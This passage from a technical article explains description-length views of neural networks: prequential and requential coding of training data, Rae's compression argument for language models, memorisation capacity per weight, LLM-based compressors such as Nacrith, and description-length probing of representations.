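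Someone who knew the bias in advance would need 881.3 bits, so learning it along the way adds 4.8. After t tosses, the estimated bias is typically off by √(p(1 − p)/t). By the earlier formula for the effect of an error δ, this adds 1/(2t ln 2) bits, or about 0.72/t, to the next toss. Over n tosses, these additions sum to roughly ½ log₂ n bits. For 1,000 tosses that is about 5 bits, half of which come from the first 32 tosses. The two-part code also adds about ½ log₂ n bits, but all at the start, when the sender states the bias.

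With k parameters, both codes add about (k/2) log₂ n bits to the entropy of the data. According to Blier and Ollivier, this holds if different parameter values give different predictions, the data come from the model with particular parameter values, and training uses all k parameters. A Bayesian code also needs a suitable prior.

Neural networks usually meet none of these conditions. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves the predictions unchanged, so many sets of weights describe the same model. No set of weights is the true source of the labels that people give to photographs. Techniques such as stopping training early keep a network from fitting the data as closely as its weights would allow.

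If the rule applied, a network with a million weights would add 7.8 million bits to the code for the labels of 50,000 images, which take only 166,000 bits without any model. The prequential formula has no term for the number of weights, so extra weights lengthen the code only if they make the predictions worse.

### The comparison of 2018

Blier and Ollivier compared the prequential code with codes that send the weights in some form. As before, the receiver already has the images and needs only the labels. Entries marked "over" count only the weights.

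| Code | MNIST, thousands of bits | MNIST, bits per label | CIFAR-10, thousands of bits | CIFAR-10, bits per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199 | 3.32 | 166 | 3.32 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8,600 | over 143 | over 428,000 | over 8,560 |
| Pruned and quantised weights | over 400 | over 6.6 | over 14,000 | over 280 |
| Random subspace | over 9.2 | over 0.15 | over 92 | over 1.8 |
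| Noisy weights (variational) | 22.2 | 0.37 | 89.0 | 1.78 |
| Prequential | 4.10 | 0.07 | 45.3 | 0.91 |
| Prequential with switching | 4.05 | 0.07 | 34.6 | 0.69 |

On CIFAR-10, the prequential code is about half as long as the variational code and more than 9,000 times shorter than the 32-bit weights. On MNIST, it is five to six times shorter than the variational code. The paper gives the variational code's length on MNIST as 22.2 thousand bits in one table and 24.1 thousand in another.

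With the older codes, choosing a model by MDL seemed to mean rejecting the networks that worked best. But the shortest prequential code on CIFAR-10 came from a network with 13 convolutional layers that reached 93.3% accuracy after training on all the data, and the network with the shortest code on MNIST reached 99.5%. Large networks could compress their data, and the earlier results had come from inefficient ways of describing the networks.

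The training method also affects the length of the code. When Blier and Ollivier trained almost the same large network again without batch normalisation (a way of rescaling the signals inside a network) or altered copies of the training images, the code was longer.

The variational code's poor result is harder to explain, since its training directly minimises the code length. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimisation may have been imperfect, that independent bell curves may approximate the true posterior poorly, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be longer than the prequential one. They doubt that the prior was the main problem, because they tried several with similar results, but they leave the question open.

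Memorising labels also doesn't shorten a prequential code. Networks can learn random labels with 100% accuracy on the training images, but this doesn't help them predict the next one. Blier and Ollivier include a proof that no other code could do better on random labels. There are fewer than 2ᵐ messages shorter than m bits, so only a tiny fraction of all label sequences can have short codes. The chance of saving more than 21 bits on 50,000 random labels is less than one in a million.

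### Catching up after a bad start

With little data, a large network can overfit and make confident wrong predictions, and encoding labels with those predictions takes more bits than using no model. The best network on CIFAR-10 began to beat uniform guessing after about 1,000 images, but it had already used so many extra bits that its total code length stayed above that of the plain labels until about 5,000 images. A network with a single wide hidden layer did worse than uniform guessing on its first 10,000 labels.

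On a small dataset, a large network may have a longer code than a small one even if it predicts better by the end, because its early mistakes still count toward the total code length. This is called the catch-up phenomenon, and it can distort comparisons between models.

Blier and Ollivier shortened their code by switching between models, a method that van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij had published in 2012. The sender tests several models on the next block, picks the best one and tells the receiver which it is. On CIFAR-10, the four options were uniform guessing, a small convolutional network, and the large network trained in either of two ways. Naming one of four options takes two bits, or about 26 bits for the 13 blocks. Switching shortened the code by 10,700 bits, from 45,300 to 34,600.

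They also tried switching between versions of one network trained for different numbers of passes through the data, up to ten. This gave 34.9 thousand bits, almost the same as with four options. Most of the deficit therefore seems to come from training a large network for too long on too few examples, and the sender can avoid it by stopping earlier. On MNIST, switching made almost no difference.

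### A training run as a compressor

In February 2023, Jack Rae applied the same reasoning to large language models in his talk "Compression for AGI". The abstract, which Fu circulated, calls language models with up to hundreds of billions of weights "state-of-the-art lossless compressors". Rae was counting the compressed length of the training data, whereas Delétang and colleagues used finished models to compress other files. This difference explains why the abstract seems to contradict the adjusted rate of 14,008% for Chinchilla 70B.

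*Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* (2024) presents Rae's argument as a theorem. Suppose a model trains once through a corpus of M tokens, in batches of B tokens, and L₁, L₂ and so on are the average losses on each batch in bits per token. Then there is a lossless code for the corpus with the length

B × (L₁ + L₂ + … + L_M/B) + length of the training code

The proof uses the prequential procedure, with each training batch as a block and one update of the weights after it.

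Suppose a model with 70 billion weights trains on a trillion tokens of four bytes each, or 4 TB of text. Its loss averages 2.8 bits per token over the whole run and is 2.6 at the end. The prequential code then takes 350 GB, just under 9% of the original size, and a 10 MB training program would add only 0.003% to that. A two-part code would take 465 GB, with 325 GB for the text at the final loss and 140 GB for the weights.

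The program nncp had already been training a network while compressing since 2019. Rae used this method to support the link between compression and general ability. According to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that summarises the talk, the area under the loss curve measures the compression rate, so a model that learns faster counts as more intelligent. Rae discussed the loss curves that Meta had published for its LLaMA models.

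The theorem is correct for the training data, but it doesn't remove the need to count the model's size for other uses. Suppose a receiver has only the training program and wants one new gigabyte of Wikipedia. To use the model, the receiver first has to build it, which takes the whole corpus. In the example, the sender would have to transmit 350 GB for that step, while the weights are only 140 GB. Rae's count applies when the receiver wants the corpus itself.

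### What the argument requires

The receiver must repeat the training exactly. SyFI found that the low-level routines in transformers often don't give the same result twice. It could build its compressor only after Thinking Machines Lab had worked out how to prevent this when running a finished model. Rounding differences do more harm in training, because a difference in one update changes the weights and therefore all later predictions.

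The sender has the whole text and can compute the probabilities for a batch at once, while the receiver has to decode it one token at a time. Both calculations must round every number identically. Ordinary training runs don't guarantee this, so the code length calculated from their logs is for a code that nobody could currently decode. But a slower program with fixed rounding should have nearly the same losses, so this hardly affects the estimated length. The time needed to repeat the training is a separate objection.

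The code must also score each example before the model trains on it. Training programs normally do this already, since they compute the loss on a batch before using it to update the weights. The final model's loss on its own training data would be the wrong figure, because the receiver doesn't have the final model while decoding.

For the same reason, repeated passes through the data don't directly shorten the code. If a run makes four passes through its corpus, only the first quarter of the loss curve counts toward the code length, because the receiver already has the text by the second pass. But the sender and receiver can both train on old data as many times as they like before the next block, and the code gets shorter if this improves their predictions of new data.

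When a network sees the same examples many times, the area under its loss curve is no longer a code length, though it may still be related to how simple the task is. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* tested this on 256 tiny tasks with four examples each. The author measured the area under each learning curve and separately worked out the length of a short description of each task. In 12 settings with a plain network, the two had correlations of 0.44 to 0.69, so simpler tasks tended to be learned faster. In a small residual network, a type common in image recognition, the correlation depended on the training method and was negative with Adam, reaching −0.51.

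If the same web page occurs 50 times in the corpus, a model that remembers it can encode the later copies in very few bits. This is real compression, because the receiver gets all 50 copies. But it shortens the total code without requiring any understanding of the page, so a short code is weaker evidence of general ability. Repetition also makes code lengths from different corpora hard to compare.

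### Settings tuned on the same data

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* assumes that the sender and receiver already share the architecture, starting weights, training method and settings. If researchers chose these by trying many options on the same data, their choice contains information about the data. Blier and Ollivier, for instance, report the network and settings that gave the shortest code.

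The usual reply is that the sender can state the choice. If both sides have a list of m configurations, naming one takes log₂ m bits, which is 10 bits for a thousand configurations and 20 for a million. A search through a million configurations would therefore lengthen the CIFAR-10 code only from 45,300 to 45,320 bits.

The sender could also avoid naming a model by averaging the predictions of all m models. The average gives the data at least 1/m of the probability the best model gives them, so the code is again at most log₂ m bits longer than the best model's code. However, the sender and receiver would both have to train every model on the list.

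The same calculation limits how many bits a search over codes can save by luck. On random labels, the chance that one particular code saves 40 bits or more is at most 2⁻⁴⁰. With a million codes to choose from, the chance that any of them saves that much is at most about one in a million. The prequential code for CIFAR-10 saves about 120,000 bits compared with the plain labels, so lucky selection can't explain the result.

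The reply works only if the list existed before anyone looked at the data, however. Researchers also invent new architectures and training methods, often after years of working with the same datasets. In principle, an invented configuration could include the answers, like the decompressor that stores the test file. The number of configurations that researchers tried doesn't show whether this has happened. To rule it out, the sender has to count the full length of the program that defines and trains the network.

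For small datasets, counting the training program could change the result. The prequential code for CIFAR-10 is 5.7 kilobytes, about 15 less than the plain labels, and the one for MNIST is 512 bytes, a saving of about 24 kilobytes. A short training script might fit within those savings, but the software library it relies on would not. Blier and Ollivier leave the program out of their code lengths, so their figures are good for comparing networks that use the same software, but don't show that the encoded labels plus a complete program would take less space than the plain labels.

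For a language model, the size of the program hardly matters. In the example with a trillion tokens, the code saves more than 3.6 TB, and even a gigabyte of software would be a small fraction of that. The tokeniser adds a few megabytes at most. The settings could hide enough information to matter only if they were enormous themselves.

This could happen if the settings include decisions about individual examples. *Towards Optimal Learning of Language Models* looks for the learning policy that minimizes the area under the loss curve, and treats selecting and ordering training data as special cases of such a policy. The receiver can't repeat a search that uses data it hasn't received yet, so the sender would have to include the resulting policy in the message. If the receiver needs to restore the original order, recording an arbitrary order for a million documents takes about 18.5 million bits.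 That is 18.5 bits per document, which is little compared with the length of most documents. But sending a separate weight for every document at every training step could take more bits than it saves.

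## How much of the code belongs to the model and how much to the data?

A prequential code transmits the data and the trained model in one message. Recovering the corpus requires the whole message, but measuring how much the model has learned requires only the model's share. No point in the message separates that share from the data's.

### Subtracting the data

The usual method takes the prequential code length and subtracts the code length of the same data under the final model:

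model's share ≈ [−log₂ p_θ₀(block 1) − log₂ p_θ₁(block 2) − …] − [−log₂ p_θ(all blocks)]

Here θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ for the final ones. The result is the regret, which was 4.8 bits for the 1,000 coin tosses. For the example model with 70 billion weights and a trillion training tokens, the regret is 350 − 325 = 25 GB, or about 2.9 bits per weight, while each weight takes up 16 bits of storage.

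*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) justifies the subtraction with the symmetry of information, a theorem about Kolmogorov complexity. Apart from small terms, the complexity of the data and the model together equals the complexity of the model plus the complexity of the data for a receiver who already has the model. Subtracting that last term from the total leaves the complexity of the model.

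The result is only an estimate. Nobody can compute these complexities, so the formula uses the lengths of actual codes, which are upper bounds, and the difference of two upper bounds can be too high or too low. Suppose the actual codes take 350 GB for the corpus and the model together and 325 GB for the corpus given the model, which puts the model's share at 25 GB. If the shortest possible programs take 340 and 300 GB, the true share is 40 GB. If they take 330 and 325 GB, it is only 5 GB.

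The second bound is especially loose if "the model" means the exact weights. Every training example moves the weights a little, so they contain traces of the data that don't show in the predictions. If a network trains once through a set of random strings, its loss never falls, so the subtraction gives about zero bits. But the final weights depend on the particular strings, and in general no short program could produce exactly those weights. Zero is a sensible estimate of how much the network has learned about predicting new strings, but nobody could rebuild the network from a file that short.

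The 25 GB in the other example also has no coding procedure behind it. The receiver needs the full 350 GB to build the model. The symmetry of information ignores computing time, so even if a 25 GB program for the model exists, it could take far longer to run than the original training.

The estimate also depends on how many times the model was trained on the data. After a single pass through a large corpus, a model usually predicts new text about as well as its training text. After many passes, it predicts the training text better, partly because it has memorised some of it. Subtracting this lower loss attributes more of the code to the model, including the memorised text.

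### The bits that teach the model nothing

Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, split the average length of a prequential code into two sums:

average code length = sum of H(block t) + sum of KL(true distribution ‖ model at step t)

H is the entropy of a block, the number of bits needed to encode it even with a perfect model. The second sum measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution at each step.

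The data's part of the code grows at a constant rate, however much the model has already learned. A coin with a 70% chance of heads has an entropy of 0.88 bits per toss. Learning this bias adds about 5 bits to the code over the first 1,000 tosses. Over the next 999,000, it adds about 5 more, while the whole code grows by about 880,000 bits. Similarly, once a language model stops improving at 2.6 bits per token, every further billion tokens add 325 MB to the code.

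Subtracting these bits from the total afterwards doesn't remove them from the message. A code that leaves them out can't deliver the exact training data. Qiu and colleagues observe that a model doesn't depend much on which examples it saw. A network trained on a different random sample of the same kind of text should be about equally good, so a receiver who only wants a good model could use any such sample.

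### Sending any sample instead of a particular one

Relative entropy coding sends a random sample from a distribution Q to a receiver who has only another distribution, P. Flamich and Gündüz (2026), in *Data Compression with Stochastic Codes*, compare it to an old form of secret writing. Two people own the same edition of a book, and the sender spells out a message by giving the distance to each next letter needed. Rare letters are farther apart, so their distances are larger numbers that take more bits. If any of several letters will do, the distance to a suitable one is shorter. In practice, a random number generator with a shared seed replaces the book.

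The simplest version uses rejection sampling. Suppose P gives heads and tails equal probability, while Q gives heads a probability of 75%. The sender wants the receiver to get a toss that follows Q, but it doesn't matter which toss. Both sides use the shared seed to generate the same numbered list of fair tosses, each paired with a random number between 0 and 1. The sender goes down the list and accepts heads every time, but accepts tails only if the paired number is at most 1/3. If the list begins with tails (0.80), tails (0.21) and heads (0.55), the sender rejects the first item, accepts the second and transmits the number 2. The receiver looks up item 2 and gets tails.

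The rule comes from the ratio of Q to P, which is 1.5 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Dividing both by the larger ratio gives acceptance probabilities of 1 for heads and 1/3 for tails. On average, six tosses contain three heads and three tails, and the sender accepts all the heads and one of the tails. Three out of four accepted tosses are therefore heads, which matches Q.

A single toss is too little to save anything, because a message takes a whole number of bits. The savings appear when each item on the list is a long sequence. These are the code lengths for 1,000 tosses:

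| What the sender transmits | Bits |
|---|---|
| Particular tosses from Q, in a code built for P | 1,000 |
| Particular tosses from Q, in a code built for Q | 811 |
| The item's number, with rejection sampling | about 586 |
| The item's number, with a better selection rule | at most 209 on average |
| Theoretical minimum, KL(Q ‖ P) | 189 |

A prequential code would take the 1,000 bits in the top row, because the receiver has only P. Of these, 811 bits come from chance in the tosses and 189 from the difference between P and Q. Relative entropy coding removes most of the 811 bits. If P and Q were the same, the sender could always pick the first item, and the message would take only a few bits for any number of tosses.

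Rejection sampling does worse than it could because its acceptance rule depends on the largest ratio of Q to P. For 1,000 tosses, the sequence with the largest ratio is all heads, which practically never occurs. The sender can also reject one item and then accept an equally good one further down, as Flamich and Gündüz point out. A better rule scores each item by combining its ratio with a random penalty that grows along the list, and picks the item with the best score. This favours items near the top, so the numbers are smaller.

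*Rejection Sampling is Optimal for Relative Entropy Coding* (Hill, Alajaji and colleagues, 2026) keeps ordinary rejection sampling and improves only the code for the item's number. The receiver also sees the shared random numbers and can use them to work out which items the sender was likely to accept. The average code length is then at most the average KL divergence, plus its logarithm, plus about 2.5 bits. For some distributions, no code can avoid the logarithmic term. The method requires the receiver to know how likely each possible Q is, and in requential coding the receiver doesn't know this.

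The bits-back argument of Hinton and van Camp also makes it possible to send a random sample in few bits. But Theis and Yosri (2021) explain in *Algorithms for the Communication of Samples* that bits-back coding always gives the receiver an exact copy of the data. Relative entropy coding can leave out the bits needed for an exact copy because it doesn't always send one.

### Requential coding step by step

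Requential coding applies this method to every batch of a training run:

1. The sender and receiver agree on an architecture, starting weights, a training method, a random seed, and the size and number of the training batches. The network they both train is the student.
2. Using the seed, both sides can have the student generate the same numbered list of candidate batches.
3. The sender also has a teacher, usually a network of the same architecture that trains on real data. The sender picks a candidate by relative entropy coding, so that the chosen batches follow the teacher's distribution.
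4. The sender transmits the candidate's number. The receiver generates that candidate directly, without going through the earlier ones.
5. Both sides train the student on the chosen batch and go back to step 2.

If Pₜ is the student at step t and Qₜ the teacher, then

code length ≈ KL(Q₀ ‖ P₀) + KL(Q₁ ‖ P₁) + …

The student learns from the real data only through the choice of candidates. The message contains neither the weights nor the real data, and the receiver never needs the teacher. The formula has no term for the number of weights or the entropy of the text. For large batches, the extra bits for encoding each number are negligible.

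The code length is roughly the area between the student's and teacher's loss curves on real data. The prequential code length is the whole area under the teacher's curve.

The choice of teacher affects the code length. A prequential code includes the full distance between the model and the truth at every step, although a single update closes only a small part of it. A requential teacher can be just far enough ahead of the student to keep it improving. Qiu and colleagues use two methods to keep the teacher close to the student. They average the teacher's weights over recent steps, so that the student doesn't have to match random fluctuations. They also periodically reset the teacher to the student's weights and retrain it on real data until it regains its earlier loss. The student isn't updated during this retraining, so the sender transmits nothing. The retrained teacher is usually closer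 to the student than the old one was.

This requires extra data and computing time from the sender. In the benchmark, the teacher could train on up to 5 billion real tokens for characters or pixels, or up to 20 billion for web text, while the student trained on 2 billion generated tokens.

### Results on text and images

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on transformers with about 100 million weights, each trained on 2 billion tokens. They used three kinds of data: English text split into single characters, small greyscale images with one token per pixel, and web text split into ordinary language-model tokens. They compared the requential code with a prequential code and with an idealised quantisation that stores each weight in exactly four bits without losing accuracy. Real four-bit formats take slightly more space and lose some accuracy, so this comparison favours quantisation.

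At four bits per weight, the model takes 400 million bits, or 0.2 bits per training token. The requential code was shorter than this on all three datasets, by a wide margin on characters and images and a smaller one on web text. The prequential code took 10 to 100 times as many bits per token as the requential code, which made it longer than even the uncompressed weights at 32 bits each.

The subtraction estimate was also well above the requential code length. Finzi and colleagues found the same on other datasets, where the estimate was typically several times larger, but the two measures mostly ranked the datasets in a similar order. They recommend the subtraction for rough comparisons because it needs only the loss curve of an ordinary training run, while measuring the requential code length takes two to ten times as long. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that neither method gives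 a signal for each batch that takes little compute and that training could optimise directly.

Qiu and colleagues calculated all these requential code lengths by drawing each batch directly from the teacher and adding up the KL divergences. Drawing batches this way has the same statistical effect on the student as the full procedure. The length of an actual message would vary by chance, but for a model trained on web text they estimate a 99% probability that it would be within 1% of the calculated length.

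They also used the method to rank datasets by how much a model can learn from them, which Finzi and colleagues call epiplexity. Each dataset had 5 billion tokens, and the model saw each token once. Uniformly random strings and trivially repetitive strings gave very short codes. Images gave much longer codes, and text gave the longest.

The other codes can't make this distinction. If the random strings used 256 symbols, their prequential code would take 40 billion bits, even though they contain nothing to learn. Prequential codes gave similar lengths for random strings, images and text, and quantisation gives the same length for every dataset. But the subtraction would also put random strings near zero, so ranking datasets doesn't always require the requential method.

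The ranking holds the number of tokens constant, not the amount of raw data. A pixel and a piece of a word are very different units, so the result doesn't show that a megabyte of text contains more to learn than a megabyte of images. The result also applies to only one type of network and one length of training.

### What the requential code leaves open

The code describes the student, not the teacher or any other existing model. To compress a finished model such as Llama 2, the sender would have to train a student on its output. The student's predictions would differ slightly from Llama 2's, and the code length would apply only to the student. Qiu and colleagues reply that pruning and quantisation also alter the model. But those methods start from the finished weights, while requential coding needs a new training run.

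Encoding is also impractically slow. For a batch with a KL divergence of K bits, the sender has to search through about 2ᴷ candidates. If teacher and student differ by 0.05 bits per token, K is about 26,000 for a benchmark batch of about 520,000 tokens, and no computer could finish the search. Flamich and Gündüz cite a proof that every method that picks from a list of random candidates has this problem, and Theis and Yosri cite a proof that no general method runs in time polynomial in the length of the message. Fast methods exist only for special cases, such as bell-shaped noise added to a single number.

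The sender can split each batch into smaller blocks, but this makes the code longer. With 20 bits per block, encoding would take roughly 700,000 times as much computation as ordinary training, and the extra bits for each number would lengthen the code by up to 70%. With 10 bits per block, encoding would take about 700 times as much, but the code could more than double. In either case, decoding takes about as long as ordinary training, provided the receiver can repeat every calculation exactly.

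A slow encoder does little harm when we measure how compressible a model is, because the argument requires only that a short message exists from which the receiver can build the student in a reasonable time. The subtraction doesn't show that such a message exists.

A third limitation is that the measured code length can only grow during training, even if the student forgets something. If the student learns French and then trains on English until it has forgotten it, the code still includes the messages that taught it French. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether a code could drop the forgotten information.

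### How much a weight can hold

Another way to measure how much information a model can store is to train it on data whose information content is known. In *How much can language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimate the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per weight, which is the figure Xu cites.

The measurement uses random strings because a model can't predict a new one from the others. Any improvement on the training strings must therefore come from memorising them. Suppose each string has 100 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 1,024. Without a model, each token takes 10 bits to encode, so each string takes 1,000. After many passes through the strings, a network assigns them higher probabilities, so they take fewer bits to encode. The total reduction across all the strings is the number of bits the network has stored.

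With few strings, the network can memorise them all. If 1,000 strings contain a million bits in total, a network with a million weights can store at most a million bits about them. The amount stored rises with the number of strings until the network is full, which happens at 3.6 million bits if each weight stores 3.6 bits. With 10,000 strings, the code length falls from 10 million bits to 6.4 million, and adding more strings no longer increases the reduction. Dividing this maximum reduction by the number of weights gives the capacity per weight.

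This is also a subtraction, but a safer one than the prequential estimate. Almost no random string has a description much shorter than itself, so the code length without the model is practically exact. The code length under the model is an upper bound, so subtracting it gives a lower bound on how much the network holds about the strings. A better training method might store more, so 3.6 bits is what training achieves in practice, not a mathematical limit.

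Real text contains patterns as well as chance details. Morris and colleagues distinguish between the information a model stores about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, and the information it stores about the process that produced the data. They trained hundreds of transformers with 500,000 to 1.5 billion weights on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised until they reached capacity. With more data, unintended memorisation fell and the models began to generalise.

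For a model with 100 million weights, the capacity is 360 million bits, slightly less than the idealised four-bit quantisation in the benchmark. But capacity doesn't show how much of that space a particular model uses. A network trained for one pass over random strings has the same capacity as one trained on English, but its requential code is far shorter. Qiu and colleagues report requential codes of about one bit per weight for language models trained on the compute-optimal amount of data. With long enough training, the code could exceed the capacity of 3.6 bits per weight, because it still includes information the student has forgotten.

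Both figures are far below the 10 to 12 bits of information in a stored 16-bit weight. Those bits also have to describe the random starting values and the chance effects of training. In a requential code, the receiver instead regenerates the starting values from the seed and repeats the training.

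## What if the receiver already has the model?

The codes described so far all deliver the model somehow, whether as weights, as training data or as choices among generated samples. A receiver who already has the model on disk needs none of this. The relevant quantity is then the conditional description length, the code length of the data when the receiver already holds some other information. If that information is a model with weights θ, an arithmetic coder gives

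L(data | θ) = −log₂ p_θ(data)

which is the log loss with nothing added. The raw compression rates of Chinchilla and Llama 2 were conditional description lengths divided by the size of the file. The ideal version is the conditional Kolmogorov complexity K(y | x), the length of the shortest program that outputs y when it can read x.

If a model is public and the receiver has already downloaded it for other purposes, the sender transmits only the compressed file. If one model serves many files, its size divided by their number may be too small to matter. Both are reasons to ignore the model's size when measuring how much data must be sent, and they hold even if the weights contain the files word for word. For the compressed size to be evidence that the model predicts well, its developers must also have fixed the weights before the data existed. Weights can't contain a text that nobody had written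 yet, so this condition closes the decompressor loophole without counting the size of the weights.

### Sharing one model across many files

Suppose a model takes up 500 MB. If it compresses only one file, the full 500 MB counts toward that file's compressed size. If it compresses a thousand files, each file's share is 500 KB, and with a million files, the share is 500 bytes.

Whether 500 KB is a lot depends on the size of the files. *Nacrith* (Tacconelli, 2026) describes a compressor that uses SmolLM2-135M, a language model whose 135 million 32-bit weights take up about 540 MB. The compressor reduces enwik8, the first 100 MB of the Wikipedia test file, to 11.74 MB, and a 334 KB government report to 30 KB. The table shows how much space each file would take up if all the files sharing the model compressed equally well.

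| Files sharing the model | Model's share per file | Total per 100 MB file | Total per 334 KB file |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 MB | 511.7 MB | 500.03 MB |
| 1,000 | 500 KB | 12.2 MB | 530 KB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 bytes | 11.7 MB | 30.7 KB |

LZMA2 compresses the same two files to 24.9 MB and 73 KB without any model. Dividing the model's size among a thousand large files makes its share of each total minor. With a thousand small reports, each one plus its share of the model would still take up more space than the uncompressed text, and it would take about 12,000 such reports to beat LZMA2.

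The number of files is an assumption about how people will use the model, and the mathematics doesn't determine it. Assuming a million files can make each file's share of the model's size almost negligible, so any compression rate that divides the model's size among files should include the number of files assumed.

### Text from after the training cutoff

Tacconelli's result on enwik8, 11.74% of the original size, is a conditional description length. A receiver that already has SmolLM2, the Nacrith program and a matching graphics card and software can recover 100 MB of Wikipedia from 11.7 MB. CMIX, a very slow compressor that adapts to each file, reaches 14.6%, so the 500 MB of weights save about 2.9 MB on this file. Tacconelli writes that leaving out the weights is the convention for all compressors based on language models, including those of Delétang and colleagues. However, Delétang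 and colleagues reported rates both with and without the weights.

The result doesn't show how well the model predicts unfamiliar text because, as Tacconelli acknowledges, its training data almost certainly included Wikipedia. It also doesn't isolate the language model's contribution, because the arithmetic coder's precision affects the compression rate. In a test on the first megabyte of enwik8, the language model with a basic arithmetic coder used 1.82 bits per byte. The coder divided its interval into 65,536 slots and had to give at least one to each of the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary. Three-quarters of the interval went to these minimum probabilities, which added as much as two bits per token. With 16.8 million slots, the rate fell to 1.30 bits per byte.

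Most of the further drop to 0.90 came from a table of short token sequences that starts empty and grows as Nacrith processes the text. When the table gives a confident prediction, Nacrith skips the language model. The sender and receiver both build the table from text they have already processed, so it is a small prequential code inside the larger compressor, and its contribution comes from the file itself rather than from pretraining.

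To control for memorisation, Tacconelli compressed the technical report of the English Indices of Deprivation 2025, which the UK government published in October 2025, a year after the release of SmolLM2-135M. Nacrith reduced the report to 30,171 bytes, or 9.0% of its size, compared with 47,897 bytes for CMIX and 72,552 for LZMA2. Pretraining therefore helped with a document that could not have been in the training data.

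Tacconelli also argues that memorisation can't be the main reason for the good results on older texts, because the rate on the new report is better than the 11.5% on an extract from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. This comparison is weak because the report is easier for ordinary compressors too, with gzip taking 2.19 bits per byte on it and 2.85 on *Alice*. Comparing Nacrith with CMIX on each text is more informative. Nacrith's file was 44% smaller than CMIX's on *Alice* and 37% smaller on the new report, so most of its advantage remains on new text. Memorised passages of *Alice* could explain some of the difference between the two figures, but so could the report's greater length, which gives CMIX more text to adapt to.

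This is only one document, and the model may have been trained on some of its standard wording, since earlier editions of the Indices came out in 2015 and 2019. A larger sample of unrelated new texts would give a more reliable estimate, and attempts to rank models by how well they compress new text depend on such samples.

### Sutskever's argument for pretraining

The receiver can hold a dataset instead of a finished model. Sutskever used this idea in his 2023 talk "An Observation on Generalization", at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, to explain why training on unlabelled data helps with a later task that isn't part of the training objective. In supervised learning, a standard theorem guarantees low error on new data if the training error is low, the model has fewer degrees of freedom than there are training examples, and the training data and new data come from the same distribution. He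 knew of no comparable guarantee for unsupervised learning.

Let X be the unlabelled data and Y the data for the later task. A good compressor given X and Y together will use patterns in X to shorten its description of Y. The number of bits it saves, compared with compressing X and Y separately, measures the structure they share.

Sutskever mentioned simple ciphers as an example of a hidden relation between two datasets. Suppose X is a large library of English, and Y is a new English text in which someone has replaced each letter with another according to a fixed key. There are 26! possible keys, so specifying a key takes about 88 bits. A receiver who has X can learn English from it, so Y takes only about 88 bits more than the same text without the cipher.

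The general statement is an inequality, which Kim (2024), in *An Observation on Generalization*, a set of slides about the talk, writes as

K(Y | X) ≤ |C(Y | X)| + K(C) + O(1)

Here |C(Y | X)| is the number of bits a compressor C needs to encode Y when it has access to X. K(C) is the length of the shortest program for C, and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on the data. As with ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, the decompressor plus the compressed file gives an upper bound, so no compressor can beat the ideal one by much more than the length of its own program.

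The model's size appears in this inequality as part of K(C). If C contains an already trained network of 140 GB, K(C) could be that large, and the inequality would be almost useless for a small file Y. If C instead trains a network on X, its program can be short, because the receiver already has X and can compute the weights from it. Sutskever's argument uses the second approach.

He also claimed that an ideal compressor doesn't need a separate way to consult X, since compressing X and Y together works just as well. He left the proof out of the talk because he considered it too tricky. The claim follows from the symmetry of information, by which adding Y to X lengthens the shortest program by K(Y | X), apart from small terms.

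These are theorems about an ideal compressor that nobody can build, and they don't imply that pretraining helps. If X is random noise, K(Y | X) is about the same as K(Y). As Sutskever pointed out, the ideal compressor uses everything in X that helps compress Y, but in this case nothing in X helps. The theorems also ignore computing time, so K(Y | X) would be tiny even if the only useful thing in X were a copy of Y encrypted with a short key, although no practical training method could recover Y from it.

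The step from ideal compressors to neural networks is a conjecture. Sutskever compared a network to a small computer and gradient descent, the usual training method, to a search over the programs it can run. On this view, larger networks come closer to the ideal compressor. He said the theory explains neural networks "if you squint hard enough", according to the transcript in *On Ilya Sutskever's A Theory of Unsupervised Learning*. He gave no theorem in the talk that limits how far gradient descent falls short of the shortest program. Ordinary training also minimises only the log loss on the data, and he noted that a full description would also have to include the parameters.

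As evidence, he described iGPT, an OpenAI model from 2020 that learned to predict the next pixel of an image. As its predictions improved, a simple classifier that took the network's internal activations as input became more accurate. The approach reached 99% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and came close to the best unsupervised methods of the time on ImageNet, a larger image collection. He explained that accurate pixel prediction requires finding long-range patterns in an image, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*.

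The experiment fits the conjecture but doesn't test how close the network came to an ideal compressor. Sutskever also said the theory doesn't explain why such a simple classifier can use the activations. K(Y | X) is the length of the shortest program of any kind that produces Y from X, but a simple classifier can use only information in a convenient form.

### Measuring a representation by its code length

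Researchers often study a network by training a small classifier, called a probe, on its internal activations, for example to identify whether each word is a noun or a verb. High accuracy doesn't show how easily the probe could find the answer, because it may have needed a lot of training data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) point out in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* that, in theory, a transformer's activations preserve everything in its input. The useful question is therefore how accessible the information is.

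In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), Voita and Titov proposed using the code length of labels to measure how easily they can be learned from a network's activations. The receiver already has the network and its activations, so only the labels need encoding. Suppose 10,000 words each have one of 16 grammatical labels. Without a model, the labels take 40,000 bits. If a prequential code takes 6,000 bits with one layer's activations and 15,000 with another's, the labels are easier to learn from the first layer, even if the probes for the two layers end up equally accurate.

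However, unpredictable labels keep adding bits to this code even after the probe has learned everything it can. The surplus description length, which Whitney and colleagues introduced in 2020, subtracts these bits. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, write it as

surplus description length = prequential code length − n × L*

where n is the number of examples and L* is the lowest average loss on new data that any setting of the weights could reach. Nobody usually knows L*, and estimating it may take far more data than a fine-tuning run has. Donoway and colleagues therefore replace it with the loss the trained model actually reaches on new examples:

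excess description length = prequential code length − n × L_test

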